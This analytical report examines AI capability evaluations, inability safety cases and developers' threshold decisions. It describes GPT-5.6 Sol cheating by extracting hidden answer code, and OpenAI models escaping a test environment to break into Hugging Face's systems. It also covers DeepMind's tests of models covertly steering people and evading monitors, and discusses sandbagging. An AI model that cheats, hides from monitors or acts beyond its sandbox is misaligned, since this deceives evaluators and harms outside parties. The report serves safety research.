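| 50% | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| 20% | About 52 hours |
| 10% | About 200 hours |
| 1% | About 12,000 hours |
| 0.1% | About 650,000 hours |

Twelve thousand hours is about six years of full-time work. A developer who trusted the curve could claim a success rate below 1% for Opus 4.5 only on tasks longer than that. Even a 1% success rate is high for a safety case if users can make many attempts.

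### Why the tail is the hardest part to read

No data support the last four rows of the table. METR (2026) noted in a March review of its methods that none of its roughly 230 tasks was longer than 30 hours. The curve for Opus 4.5 still predicts a 26% chance of success at 30 hours, so METR had never observed the model on tasks long enough that the curve predicts it would almost always fail.

Other curves fit the observed range about as well but give very different predictions beyond it. The Cauchy curve, which METR tried on a later model, falls much more slowly at the extremes than the logistic curve. Drawn through the same two points for Opus 4.5, it predicts 24% success at 30 hours, almost the same as the logistic curve, but it doesn't reach 1% until more than 10²⁴ hours.

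A steeper curve has the opposite effect. METR found that reasonable changes to the fit could raise recent models' 80% horizons by up to 100% and lower their 50% horizons by up to 35%. If both changes applied in full to Opus 4.5, its chance of success would fall to 1% on tasks of about 200 hours instead of 12,000. A developer could therefore make its safety margin look wide or narrow through its choice of curve, and the test results would not show which choice was right.

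Occasional failures on the easiest tasks can also make a model seem better at long ones, because they make the fitted logistic curve shallower and so raise its tail. When METR replaced Claude Opus 4.6's results on every task under 15 minutes with perfect scores, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9.

Even a correct curve would not show how success is distributed across tasks of similar difficulty. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An average success rate of 1% might mean that the model reliably does one harmful task in 100, or that it does each of them once in 100 attempts. In the first case, an attacker who needs that particular task done can rely on the model, while in the second the attacker has to keep trying.

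Better data at the extremes would be very hard to collect. METR explained in its January note that it doesn't report 99% horizons because it would need about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. Measuring a 1% success rate would presumably take about as many tasks, each long enough to occupy an expert for weeks or years. After METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks that month, it had 31 that take people eight hours or more, and had timed people on only five of them.

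With the larger task set, the estimate of Opus 4.5's 50% horizon rose from 289 minutes to 320, well within the original estimate's uncertainty range. So the middle of the curve is fairly stable when the tasks change, at least for this model.

### Three answers for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software. By cheating, METR means exploiting a fault in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The 50% horizon depended mostly on how METR scored these attempts:

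| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it didn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It relied instead on other test scores and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

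Counting a cheated attempt as a failure is cautious when arguing that a model can do the work, but not when arguing that it can't, because a model that found a shortcut may also have been able to do the task properly. Under Harding and Sharadin's definition, evaluators would discard the attempt, since the model wasn't trying to do the task as set. But discarding these attempts removed all the data on several of the most informative long tasks, so the upper end of the interval rose to 11,400 hours.

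Counting every cheat as a success overstates the model's ability if the developer wants to measure programming skill. It may be more accurate if the feared harm is a cyberattack, where finding an unintended way in is much of the skill. Evaluators could learn more by fixing the faults and running the tasks again.

### Whether human time is the right measure

Two tasks that take a person equally long may not be equally hard for a model. METR reported in a January note that time horizons on visual computer-use tasks are 40 to 100 times shorter than on software tasks, partly because models perceive images poorly. A time horizon measured on software tasks is therefore weak evidence about harms that depend on practical laboratory work.

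Even within software, difficulty doesn't rise evenly with human time. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming a straight-line relationship between difficulty and the logarithm of human time. Difficulty barely rose between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and those that take 30, then climbed steadily for longer tasks. Extending a time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Fithian used item response theory but tied difficulty to human time, which answers part of Voudouris and colleagues' objection.

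The human times are also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a blog post by ErnestScribbler (2026), found that a systematic error as large as the usual differences between people would change a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting people's failed attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. METR's figures are therefore better evidence about the pace of progress than about one model's limits, but a safety case usually concerns one model.

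METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. On 20 November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reported that some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but that models did worse on tasks that require judgment. For example, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful.

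Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that time horizons greatly overstate what models can do in real work, citing data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. He may be right about ordinary research, where goals are vague and success is hard to check. But a developer should be cautious about relying on this argument in a safety case, because some harmful tasks are more like METR's original tasks than like office work. For example, an attacker trying to steal a file has a clear goal and can tell at once whether the model has succeeded.

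## Two inability arguments examined

AISI and Google DeepMind have each published an inability argument in enough detail for outsiders to check it claim by claim. AISI's is a template with no results for any system, while DeepMind's is about its Gemini 2.5 Pro model. Both use test scores to support a claim about what a model could do outside the tests, so both need premises that justify inferring capability from performance.

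### AISI's template for cyberattacks

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out a template for inability arguments, which the AI Security Institute (AISI) wrote with the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. AISI calls the template a proof of concept in a short summary, *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*, and says that evaluators already make an inability argument implicitly whenever they use capability tests to show that a system is safe. Writing the argument out makes it easier to see where people disagree.

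The claim to be defended is that deploying the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. The developer supports it as follows:

1. It divides attacks into conventional and novel ones. Nobody can list novel attacks in advance, so for those the developer relies on monitoring after release and a plan for taking the system offline.
2. For conventional attacks, it lists risk models, each of which combines an attacker, a method and a target. In the main example, the system helps a technically minded non-expert, such as a data analyst, to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The analyst has several weeks and up to $1,000.
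3. It chooses proxy tasks, which here are exercises in finding a string of text hidden in a practice system. It also sets the score that would match a professional with one to three years' experience in cybersecurity.
4. It tests the system and finds that the score is below that level.
5. It argues that the testers brought out as much of the system's ability as the attacker could.

The argument is easiest to check from the bottom up, starting with the test score:

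| Claim | Kind of claim | Premise needed to reach it from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| The system scored below the professional's level | Performance | None, if the testers recorded the results correctly |
| It would also have scored below that level for the attacker | Capability on the tasks | The testers elicited enough, and the system did not sandbag |
| It could not raise the non-expert to a professional's level in a real attack | Capability of a person with the system | The tasks and the threshold represent real attacks |
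| It poses no unacceptable risk through any conventional attack | Capability across all such attacks | The developer examined the easiest risk models |

The argument moves from performance to capability in the second row, and each later row extends the capability claim to more people or situations. A developer with flawless test records could therefore still be wrong at three points.

For the step to the second row, Goemans and colleagues consider two reasons a score might be too low, inadequate elicitation and sandbagging, and assume there are no others. A faulty task could also make the score too low, which the template addresses only through independent review of the results. In 2024 they thought then-current models were very unlikely to be capable of sandbagging, and they relied mainly on fine-tuning to rule it out. They acknowledged that fine-tuning is limited because a government might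 have better training examples than the evaluators, such as a private database of software weaknesses.

The step to the third row depends on knowing how well people do the same tasks without the system. Goemans and colleagues admit that volunteers in an experiment may not share a real attacker's motivation or constraints, and that a shortage of reliable data on this makes the argument less credible. They also list as a defeater that evaluators may be tempted to choose tasks the system does badly on.

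The template's definition of uplift is also a problem because it counts only improvements that raise an attacker to the next tier. Suppose non-experts solve 10% of the tasks alone and professionals solve 40%. A system that helps non-experts solve 38% would nearly quadruple their success and still pass the test. Conservative thresholds, which Goemans and colleagues recommend for other reasons, would reduce this problem. AISI says confidence in the argument should fall as results approach the threshold.

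The last step assumes that a system unable to help with the least sophisticated attacks is unlikely to help with harder ones. This is plausible when the system works alone, but less plausible when a person is using it. A model that does little for a beginner who doesn't know what to ask could still save an expert weeks of work.

The claim about novel attacks rests directly on three pieces of evidence, about monitoring, revising the case and responding to emergencies, with no argument connecting them to the claim. Feakins and colleagues criticised this kind of omission. The evidence also concerns how the developer would react to an attack, so it doesn't support a claim of inability.

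Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that the template does not address AI systems that attack by themselves, or systems that let people attack more often without becoming more skilled. It also treats every claim as either true or false. Suppose a developer needs five premises and is 90% confident in each. If the premises are independent, its confidence that all five hold is only 59% (0.9⁵). Depending on how they are related, the figure could be anywhere from 50% to 90%. Goemans and colleagues suggest further research on attaching probabilities to claims. They think the core challenge may be knowing whether a developer has found every relevant risk model and run enough kinds of test.

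*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, a later paper, includes a checklist of defeaters for inability arguments about cyber misuse. One is circular reasoning, in which a test's designers assumed that AI systems lack the ability the test is meant to measure. Another is a shift in meaning, such as using "uplift" in a stricter sense at the top of the argument than at the bottom.

*Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) applies inability arguments to a different harm, the manipulation of people by models. It distinguishes direct arguments from indirect ones, in which the reason an attempt would fail is that the model lacks some skill that manipulation requires. The paper recommends direct arguments where possible. DeepMind's case is indirect because it is based on two missing skills.

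### DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

In May 2025, Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*. It concerns scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. Its conclusion is that the models it tested, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, were almost certainly incapable of causing severe harm in this way while in use inside the company. An external review, Barrett, Bloomfield, Campos Zabala and colleagues' *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), describes the argument roughly as follows:

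1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need two capabilities. One is stealth, the ability to act without its overseers noticing, at the level of the most skilled humans. The other is at least basic situational awareness, which includes knowing facts about itself and its surroundings and using them to get things done.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks that level of stealth, or it lacks sufficient situational awareness.
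3. It therefore could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned.

The argument is valid, so its conclusion is true if both premises are. A burglar who needs both a key and an alarm code can't get in if he lacks either one. The conclusion would also still hold if DeepMind were wrong about only one of the two capabilities. If the two judgments were independent, 80% confidence that each capability was absent would justify 96% confidence that at least one was. But both judgments rely on the same kind of test, so sandbagging or poor elicitation could undermine both at once.

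An earlier sketch helps show which part of the risk each capability affects. Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, divide the risk into three factors:

chance that scheming leads to an unacceptable outcome = chance that the system can scheme × chance that it does so if it can × chance of that outcome if it does

DeepMind's claim about situational awareness bears on the first factor, and its claim about stealth bears mostly on the last. Its argument doesn't rely on the middle factor, which depends on propensity, because DeepMind assumes the model might be misaligned. Balesni and colleagues warned that many of the assumptions such arguments need had not yet been confidently met.

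DeepMind set the bar at top human-level stealth. It reasoned that ordinary oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging or taking over the company, so a model under comparable oversight would need to be just as skilled to do so. But this makes the conclusion depend on the oversight, and a claim that a model cannot get past its overseers belongs in a control argument.

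The evidence for the second premise came from 16 tests. Five tested stealth, including concealing a forbidden action, getting past an automatic monitor and covertly steering a person's decision. DeepMind compared the model's results on these five with those of humans. Gemini 2.5 Pro did badly at concealing a forbidden action and getting past the monitor. But Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) report in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, a follow-up to the review, that the model did better than humans on two of the five tests. In the tests of steering decisions, models swayed people 35% to 56% of the time without being detected.

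The other 11 tests concerned situational awareness, and DeepMind counted the model as failing them overall. DeepMind called thresholds in its paper "somewhat arbitrary" and said its human baselines "should be taken with a pinch of salt".

### How outsiders reviewed it

The six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the case for three months, or about four person-months in all. They used Assurance 2.0, which requires a stated reason for every step in an argument. Bloomfield, one of the six, had helped to develop it. The reviewers read DeepMind's paper separately before discussing it, to avoid influencing each other. They then searched for defeaters, made their own list of ways the model could cause harm, and built "counter-cases", structured arguments that the case does not justify its conclusion.

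To weigh the evidence, the reviewers asked, as Kaur does, whether each set of results would be more likely if a claim were true than if it were false. They gave their verdicts in words, because they thought any numbers would be too subjective:

| Claim | What it is about | Support from the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro does worse than humans on the stealth tests | Performance | Moderate |
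| The stealth tests reflect the stealth that real scheming requires | The link between performance and capability | Moderate |
| The model lacks top human-level stealth | Capability | Weak |
| The model fails the awareness tests | Performance | Moderate |
| A model that fails the awareness tests lacks basic situational awareness | The link between performance and capability | Weak |
| The model lacks sufficient situational awareness | Capability | Weak |

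The verdicts on capability are weak because the failures have other plausible explanations. For example, a model might fail an awareness test because it uses tools badly or gives up too early. The same model might succeed with better software around it.

These verdicts deserve some caution because two members of the team did the weighing and found the process more useful than its outputs. Their reasons for the verdicts seem sound, though, and DeepMind itself had listed several of the same problems.

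The reviewers also questioned whether severe harm requires both capabilities. They thought a model with enough stealth might not need much awareness if its instructions already contained the necessary information, and a model without stealth might not need to hide if the people around it approved of its actions. They recommended that DeepMind show that both capabilities are absent, not just one.

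The reviewers offered two historical cases as evidence that severe harm doesn't require exceptional stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. DeepMind had not defined severe harm, so the reviewers set their own threshold, which included losses above $1 billion. Knight Capital's loss falls well short of that, but the CrowdStrike crash is a good counterexample to the claim that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. Both incidents were accidents, but a saboteur could try to disguise a similar change as a mistake.

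The reviewers also found that the tests mostly measured the model alone, while the case was about a deployed system. In their diagram of such a system, the language model is one of 11 components, which also include memory, tools, monitors and human reviewers. Memory could let a system learn about its surroundings over many sessions, which single-session tests would miss. DeepMind's conclusion would therefore need another argument that the other components don't add the missing capabilities.

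### Weighing the case against the tests

One of the reviewers' counter-cases argues that DeepMind's tests cannot support its claim that the capabilities are absent. It has six parts, and the reviewers consider any one of them sufficient if it is strong enough. Some are objections to these particular tests, while others would apply to any test of behaviour:

| Objection | What would answer it | Applies to any behavioural test? |
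|---|---|---|
| The model may have sandbagged | Fine-tuning on the tested tasks | Partly |
| The awareness tests are too narrow | A wider range of tests, over several sessions | No |
| The stealth tests provide less evidence than their number suggests | More distinct tests and better human baselines | No |
| Tests of behaviour alone cannot give enough assurance | Other evidence, or independent safeguards | Yes |
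| The tests record actions, not awareness | Better elicitation, or evidence from inside the model | Partly |
| Nobody has argued that one type of evidence is enough | Other types of evidence, or that missing argument | Yes |

The objection about narrow awareness tests seems the strongest. According to the reviewers, nine of the 11 tests measured the same ability, noticing that a task was impossible without changing a settings file. The other two each measured something different, so the reviewers counted about three distinct tests. The correction for similar attempts that Kaur uses gives a comparable answer. If the nine results were perfectly correlated, they would count as one independent test, for a total of three. With a correlation of 0.5, they would count as 9/(1 + 8 × 0.5) = 1.8 tests, for a total of 3.8. DeepMind could fix this by writing more varied tests and stating what it means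 by "basic" awareness.

Better tests would also largely answer the objection about stealth. The reviewers found that only two of the five tests meaningfully supported DeepMind's claim. Two others, including the one about steering decisions, were weak evidence against it. They gave little weight to the remaining test, a long strategic task, because a model could fail it through poor planning rather than a lack of stealth. This criticism is weaker than it looks, because if real sabotage also requires planning, a model that can't plan can't carry it out, however stealthy it is. But the developer would then have to rely on nobody giving the model a tool that plans for it.

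The reviewers point out that DeepMind used no technique to prevent sandbagging. DeepMind can't reply that its models have shown little tendency to sandbag, because its claim is meant to hold even if the model is misaligned. The experiments with locked models suggest that fine-tuning on the tested tasks would answer much of this objection wherever evaluators have good examples to train on.

The objection that tests record actions rather than awareness largely repeats the objection about sandbagging. The reviewers worry that a model might be aware of its situation and choose not to act on it. But a safety case doesn't have to settle what a model is aware of. On Harding and Sharadin's account, capability depends on whether the model would succeed if it tried, so the developer needs tests in which it can be confident that the model was trying. Evidence from such tests would answer both objections,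 so the two are hardly independent. The reviewers criticized the awareness tests for the same lack of independence.

The two objections that apply to any behavioural test are harder to answer. The reviewers write that systems capable of severe harm typically need failure probabilities of around one in a billion, which no known method can demonstrate through testing alone. They are right about the limits of testing, as Butler and Finelli showed for flight software, but they don't derive the figure for an AI model used inside a company. As with a reactor's protection software, the required probability depends on what else would prevent the harm, and DeepMind's paper did not describe its oversight in enough detail to work out that probability. The reviewers have the same difficulty in their follow-up, where Barrett and colleagues set a limit of one in 10,000 for an imaginary company's safety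 case and list the lack of any derivation as an open defeater.

The objection to relying on one type of evidence is more modest and more convincing. DeepMind relied almost entirely on behavioural tests, which ONR would not accept alone for a reactor's safety software. According to the reviewers, DeepMind never argued that such tests were enough to support a claim about severe harm.

### DeepMind's own doubts and its part in the review

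DeepMind had already published many of the doubts about its case. The reviewers list 20 defeaters, and mark ten of them as ones DeepMind had noted itself. They include these possibilities:

- A model might work faster than its overseers, or have more opportunities to cause harm than a human employee.
- A model might have some superhuman skill, such as in programming, that lets it cause harm without much stealth.
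- Oversight of AI might be weaker than oversight of people, because of the volume of work to check or the cost of checking it.
- The tests might be too difficult or too specific, so that failing them says little about real sabotage.
- Sandbagging, recognition of the test or poor elicitation might have lowered the scores, and better software might later raise them.

DeepMind called its defeaters important but expected the case to hold in the near future, which it put at about four months for a model's immediate successors. This falls short of Assurance 2.0 because DeepMind neither resolved the defeaters nor explained why the remaining risk was acceptable. The possibility that the tests were too difficult is especially damaging because even a capable model might have failed them.

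DeepMind played a small part in the review. Phuong explained the intended meaning of the main claim before the project began, and DeepMind could comment on a draft near the end. The reviewers believed DeepMind had deliberately worded the claim broadly, assuming that oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. If so, oversight was even more important to the argument than the 16 tests suggest.

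The best defence of DeepMind's case is that it may never have been meant to justify a deployment. The reviewers judged it by the standard for a deployment decision, but they could not tell whether DeepMind had used it for one. The model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro cites the case, while DeepMind's safety framework describes its approach to misalignment as exploratory. If the case was meant as research, its open defeaters are normal. The reviewers praised the paper as unusually explicit about its structure and doubts, and said its shortcomings reflected the state of the field.

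### Trying to reuse the case

The follow-up tested whether another organisation could rely on DeepMind's argument. Over 12 weeks, a team of four worked on a safety case for RobotCorp, a fictional company whose robots share a workspace with people. RobotCorp wanted its engineers to use a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5. The team tried to build on DeepMind's case as a manufacturer might use the safety documents for a component it had bought.

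Reusing DeepMind's inability argument for RobotCorp didn't work well. DeepMind's claim covered only internal use under its own oversight, which a customer wouldn't have. RobotCorp also wanted to keep losses from faulty code below $10 million, a hundredth of the threshold the reviewers had assumed for DeepMind. The team had to add monitoring and other controls, and even then it changed the decision from whether to deploy the agent to whether to keep developing the controls. Of the 18 defeaters it recorded for RobotCorp's case, 11 concerned the inability argument, which it planned to remove.

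Barrett and colleagues conclude that DeepMind's case was arguably a control case. They think a genuine inability case, with no assumptions about oversight, would be very useful to companies that build on AI models. But they expect such cases to stop being viable for the most capable systems, and cite the stealth and situational awareness that OpenAI's agents showed in the Hugging Face incident. They recommend that developers making any kind of safety case publish the conditions under which its claim holds and what customers must do to maintain them, as suppliers of safety-critical parts for cars and railways already do.

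## Decisions when a capability can be neither shown nor ruled out

A developer has to decide whether to release a model even when its tests don't settle whether the model is dangerous. The largest developers have written policies for this decision based on capability thresholds, the levels of capability at which they must strengthen their safeguards. At the start of several of the most important decisions since May 2025, the developer could not show whether the model had reached a threshold.

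### How evidence becomes a decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. For example, a model is High in biology and chemistry if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target from a general instruction. OpenAI commits not to release a High model until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. A Critical model could cause severe harm before release, so the framework requires OpenAI to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

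Somebody has to infer from test results whether a model has reached a threshold. At OpenAI, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a model needs, and the company's leadership decides. To account for sandbagging, OpenAI's framework requires evaluators either to use elicitation that overcomes it or to work from a conservative upper bound on what the model would have scored if it had tried.

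In the earlier example of a safety buffer, the model becomes dangerous when it can complete 60% of a set of tasks, and the evaluators allow 25 percentage points for what they may have missed and for better tools.

| Score | Finding | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Below 35% | Ruled out | Keeps its ordinary safeguards |
| 35% to 59% | Not ruled out | Adds safeguards, unless it finds better evidence that the model is far enough below the threshold |
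| 60% or more | Reached | Adds safeguards |

The middle row shifts the burden of proof to the developer. According to *Activating ASL3 protections*, the policy Anthropic followed in 2025 required stronger safeguards if a model reached a threshold, and also if the company had not yet determined that the model was "sufficiently far below" it. If a policy required those safeguards only for models shown to be dangerous, a model that scored 40% would go without them. Anthropic's rule also removes an incentive to test badly, because a developer can't avoid the safeguards by leaving a model's capability in doubt.

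### Claude Opus 4 and a lost margin

Anthropic first acted on such doubt in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Its Responsible Scaling Policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). All its earlier models had used ASL-2, which included training them to refuse dangerous requests. For Opus 4, it used ASL-3, which was meant to withstand determined misuse and theft. Anthropic added more than 100 security controls, mainly against theft of the model's parameters, and filters that block a narrow range of information about biological weapons. The threshold for ASL-3 was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical education to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

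Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4 did clearly better than Claude Sonnet 3.7, an earlier model, on some of the proxy tasks for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Some outside red-teamers also said it performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tested before. Anthropic concluded that it could no longer rule out that Opus 4 had reached the capability threshold for these protections, but it did not conclude that the model had reached it.

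The evidence therefore combined observed performance with expert judgement, and it showed that the safety margin had gone. Sonnet 3.7 had also improved on the proxy tasks, but Anthropic had judged it far enough below the threshold to stay at ASL-2. Anthropic made the same judgement about Claude Sonnet 4, which had improved less than Opus 4. It also ruled out the need for ASL-4, the next level up, for Opus 4.

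Anthropic also had practical reasons for using ASL-3. After launching Sonnet 3.7, it decided to put the new safeguards on its next most advanced model even if it had not yet determined that they were necessary, partly so that it could start improving them. The use of ASL-3 is therefore weaker evidence about Opus 4's abilities than it might seem. Waiting for a firm answer would have been risky, because Anthropic found that models take longer to assess as they get closer to a threshold. It kept the option of returning Opus 4 to ASL-2 if further tests justified that.

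### OpenAI's precautionary ratings

In April 2025, OpenAI wrote in its framework that its models' limitations had made them safe to deploy even without safeguards. By June, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it was preparing for models close to High in biology. In July it treated ChatGPT agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer, as High in biology and chemistry. In February 2026 it treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI gave both ratings as a precaution because it could not show that the models were far enough below the threshold, not because it had demonstrated that either had reached it.

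A precautionary rating can later be mistaken for one based on demonstrated capability. In August 2026, OpenAI wrote that it had assessed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at High rather than Critical in cybersecurity. A reader can't tell from the label whether OpenAI had shown that Sol had High capability or had only failed to rule it out. Both findings call for the same safeguards, but they are very different evidence about the model. Developers should publish which finding led to the rating.

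### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a model-hosting company, while OpenAI was testing their cyber capabilities internally. Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack* quotes OpenAI's account, which says the models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one. Their task was to score as well as possible on a set of hacking exercises, but they left the test environment, got online and broke into Hugging Face to access data.

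The exercises measured how many set problems a model could solve, but not whether it would attack something outside its task or whether the test environment would contain such an attack. The incident showed that these models would attack outside their task, at least under those conditions, and that the environment would not contain them. It also involved a real company that detected and stopped the intrusion, whereas AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders.

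More attempts at the same exercises would not have helped, because nobody was scoring this behaviour. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a test the company later built from the hardest exercises, with decoy targets in the surrounding infrastructure. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went after the decoys in 56% of runs. If the runs were independent, the chance of five runs all missing the behaviour would be less than 2% (0.44⁵), so a small test designed to detect this behaviour could have given a warning.

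Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected to reports that the models had gone "rogue". She argued that they were doing a task OpenAI had set, with access OpenAI had given them, and that people were confusing autonomy with faulty reward functions. She is right that the incident doesn't show that the models had goals of their own. But a safety case that relied on the test environment to contain the models would have failed on either interpretation.

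The incident also showed a risk of thorough elicitation. OpenAI had reduced the models' refusals for the test, as evaluators should when they want to see the most a model can do, but this weakened a safeguard while the models were attempting to hack. OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the attack. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that its monitoring had not covered every run in which models used tools. A developer that reduces refusals for a test therefore needs stronger containment than it would for ordinary use.

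OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that employees using a model built for long tasks saw new kinds of failure that pre-release tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access to the model and wrote new tests based on the failures.

### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, an upcoming model, was Critical in cybersecurity. It based this conclusion on several days of internal test results and on expert assessments. It paused any work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements. Astra had not been involved in the Hugging Face attack.

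On 1 September, OpenAI designated Astra as Critical, the first of its models at that level. By then the company had much more specific evidence. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen those flaws during training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently, and Astra far outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol on it. During that test, Astra also found and used two unreported flaws. In expert-led assessments, it found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and a well-protected operating system and built working attacks from them.

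This finding rested on observed successes, so OpenAI didn't have to argue about what its elicitation had missed. It still involved an inference, because the threshold mentions "many" well-protected critical systems and OpenAI's main examples were one browser and one operating system. But if that inference was wrong, the mistake would make OpenAI too cautious, so the evidence doesn't have to be as strong as for an inability argument.

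In the 25 days between the two announcements, OpenAI stopped only part of its work. By 18 August it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy, and it held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. It continued smaller-scale training and tests under stricter controls. A developer that can't rule out a dangerous capability may need to keep testing the model, so a complete halt would have made it harder to find out whether the capability was there.

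### Anthropic's higher threshold

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that the new version replaced fixed safety levels with a requirement to make a strong case for safety, although ASL-3 safeguards stayed in place. The successor to the old ASL-3 threshold covers non-novel chemical and biological weapons, and a higher threshold covers novel ones. In 2026, Anthropic found that it had models past the lower threshold but none past the higher one.

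The finding about the higher threshold is an inability claim, so it depends on proxy tasks and on experts' judgement of how far the results are from real danger. Inability arguments can therefore still hold at a higher level of harm after they have failed at a lower one. But that distance is harder to measure at the higher level, because few people have the expertise to write the tests or provide examples for fine-tuning.

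thezvi's main objection is that a developer can always make a safety case that convinces itself if the release matters enough to it. The old levels at least forced Anthropic to apply certain safeguards or admit that it had not. This seems a fair criticism of any policy under which the developer both writes the argument and judges it. Outside review would help, as it did with DeepMind's scheming case, but Anthropic's policy requires it only in certain circumstances.

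### A forecast from January 2025

In January 2025, before any of these decisions, Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* reported a prediction by Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, that "inability arguments will fail over the next year". Lawrence Chan of METR told Transformer that developers had been implicitly relying on low test scores to justify their releases. Scores were rising quickly. A set of laboratory questions called Lab-Bench came out in July 2024, and by September OpenAI's o1-preview scored 75% on finding errors in laboratory instructions, close to human experts' 79%.

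The forecast was largely right about biology. Within about six months, Anthropic and OpenAI had each released a leading model with extra safeguards because they could not show that it was safe without them. In cybersecurity, OpenAI took about 13 months to reach that point. However, inability arguments first failed because developers could no longer support them, and firm evidence that a model had a dangerous capability came later. Developers still use these arguments for weaker models and higher thresholds.

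Chan expected the argument to become that the AI "cannot do dangerous things given we're looking at it super hard", and said the field was "not at all" ready for this. Transformer also quoted Geoffrey Irving, research director of what is now the AI Security Institute, who had written that nobody could yet build full safety cases for significantly more advanced models. OpenAI's doubts in September 2026 about matching the rigour of aviation suggest this is still true.

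### What a developer argues once it concedes the capability

OpenAI released Astra as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Because OpenAI had rated the model Critical, it had to argue that neither malicious users nor the model itself would cause severe harm. To prevent misuse by malicious users, it relies on trained refusals, filters, account monitoring and limits on who can use the most advanced cyber capabilities. Its main safeguard against unauthorised harmful actions by the model is alignment, meaning that the model behaves as intended, with monitoring as a second layer.

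In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around the models' training, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. If every request had the same independent chance of success, a user would have about a 93% chance of getting at least one answer within 5 requests to Sol or 30 to Astra. Astra is an improvement, but refusals alone would not stop a patient attacker. The other safeguards matter because OpenAI has a good chance of noticing 30 forbidden requests from one account.

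The evidence about propensity looks better. Astra never went after the decoys in the test that OpenAI based on the Hugging Face incident, though a count of zero attempts has the same limits as a count of 50 failures. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports that, in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour.

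OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* accepts that nobody can put a model in every possible environment. It also reports the surprising result that models that often reasoned about what a test was meant to check respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Evaluation awareness can therefore make a model look worse as well as better, so the effect is harder to correct for.

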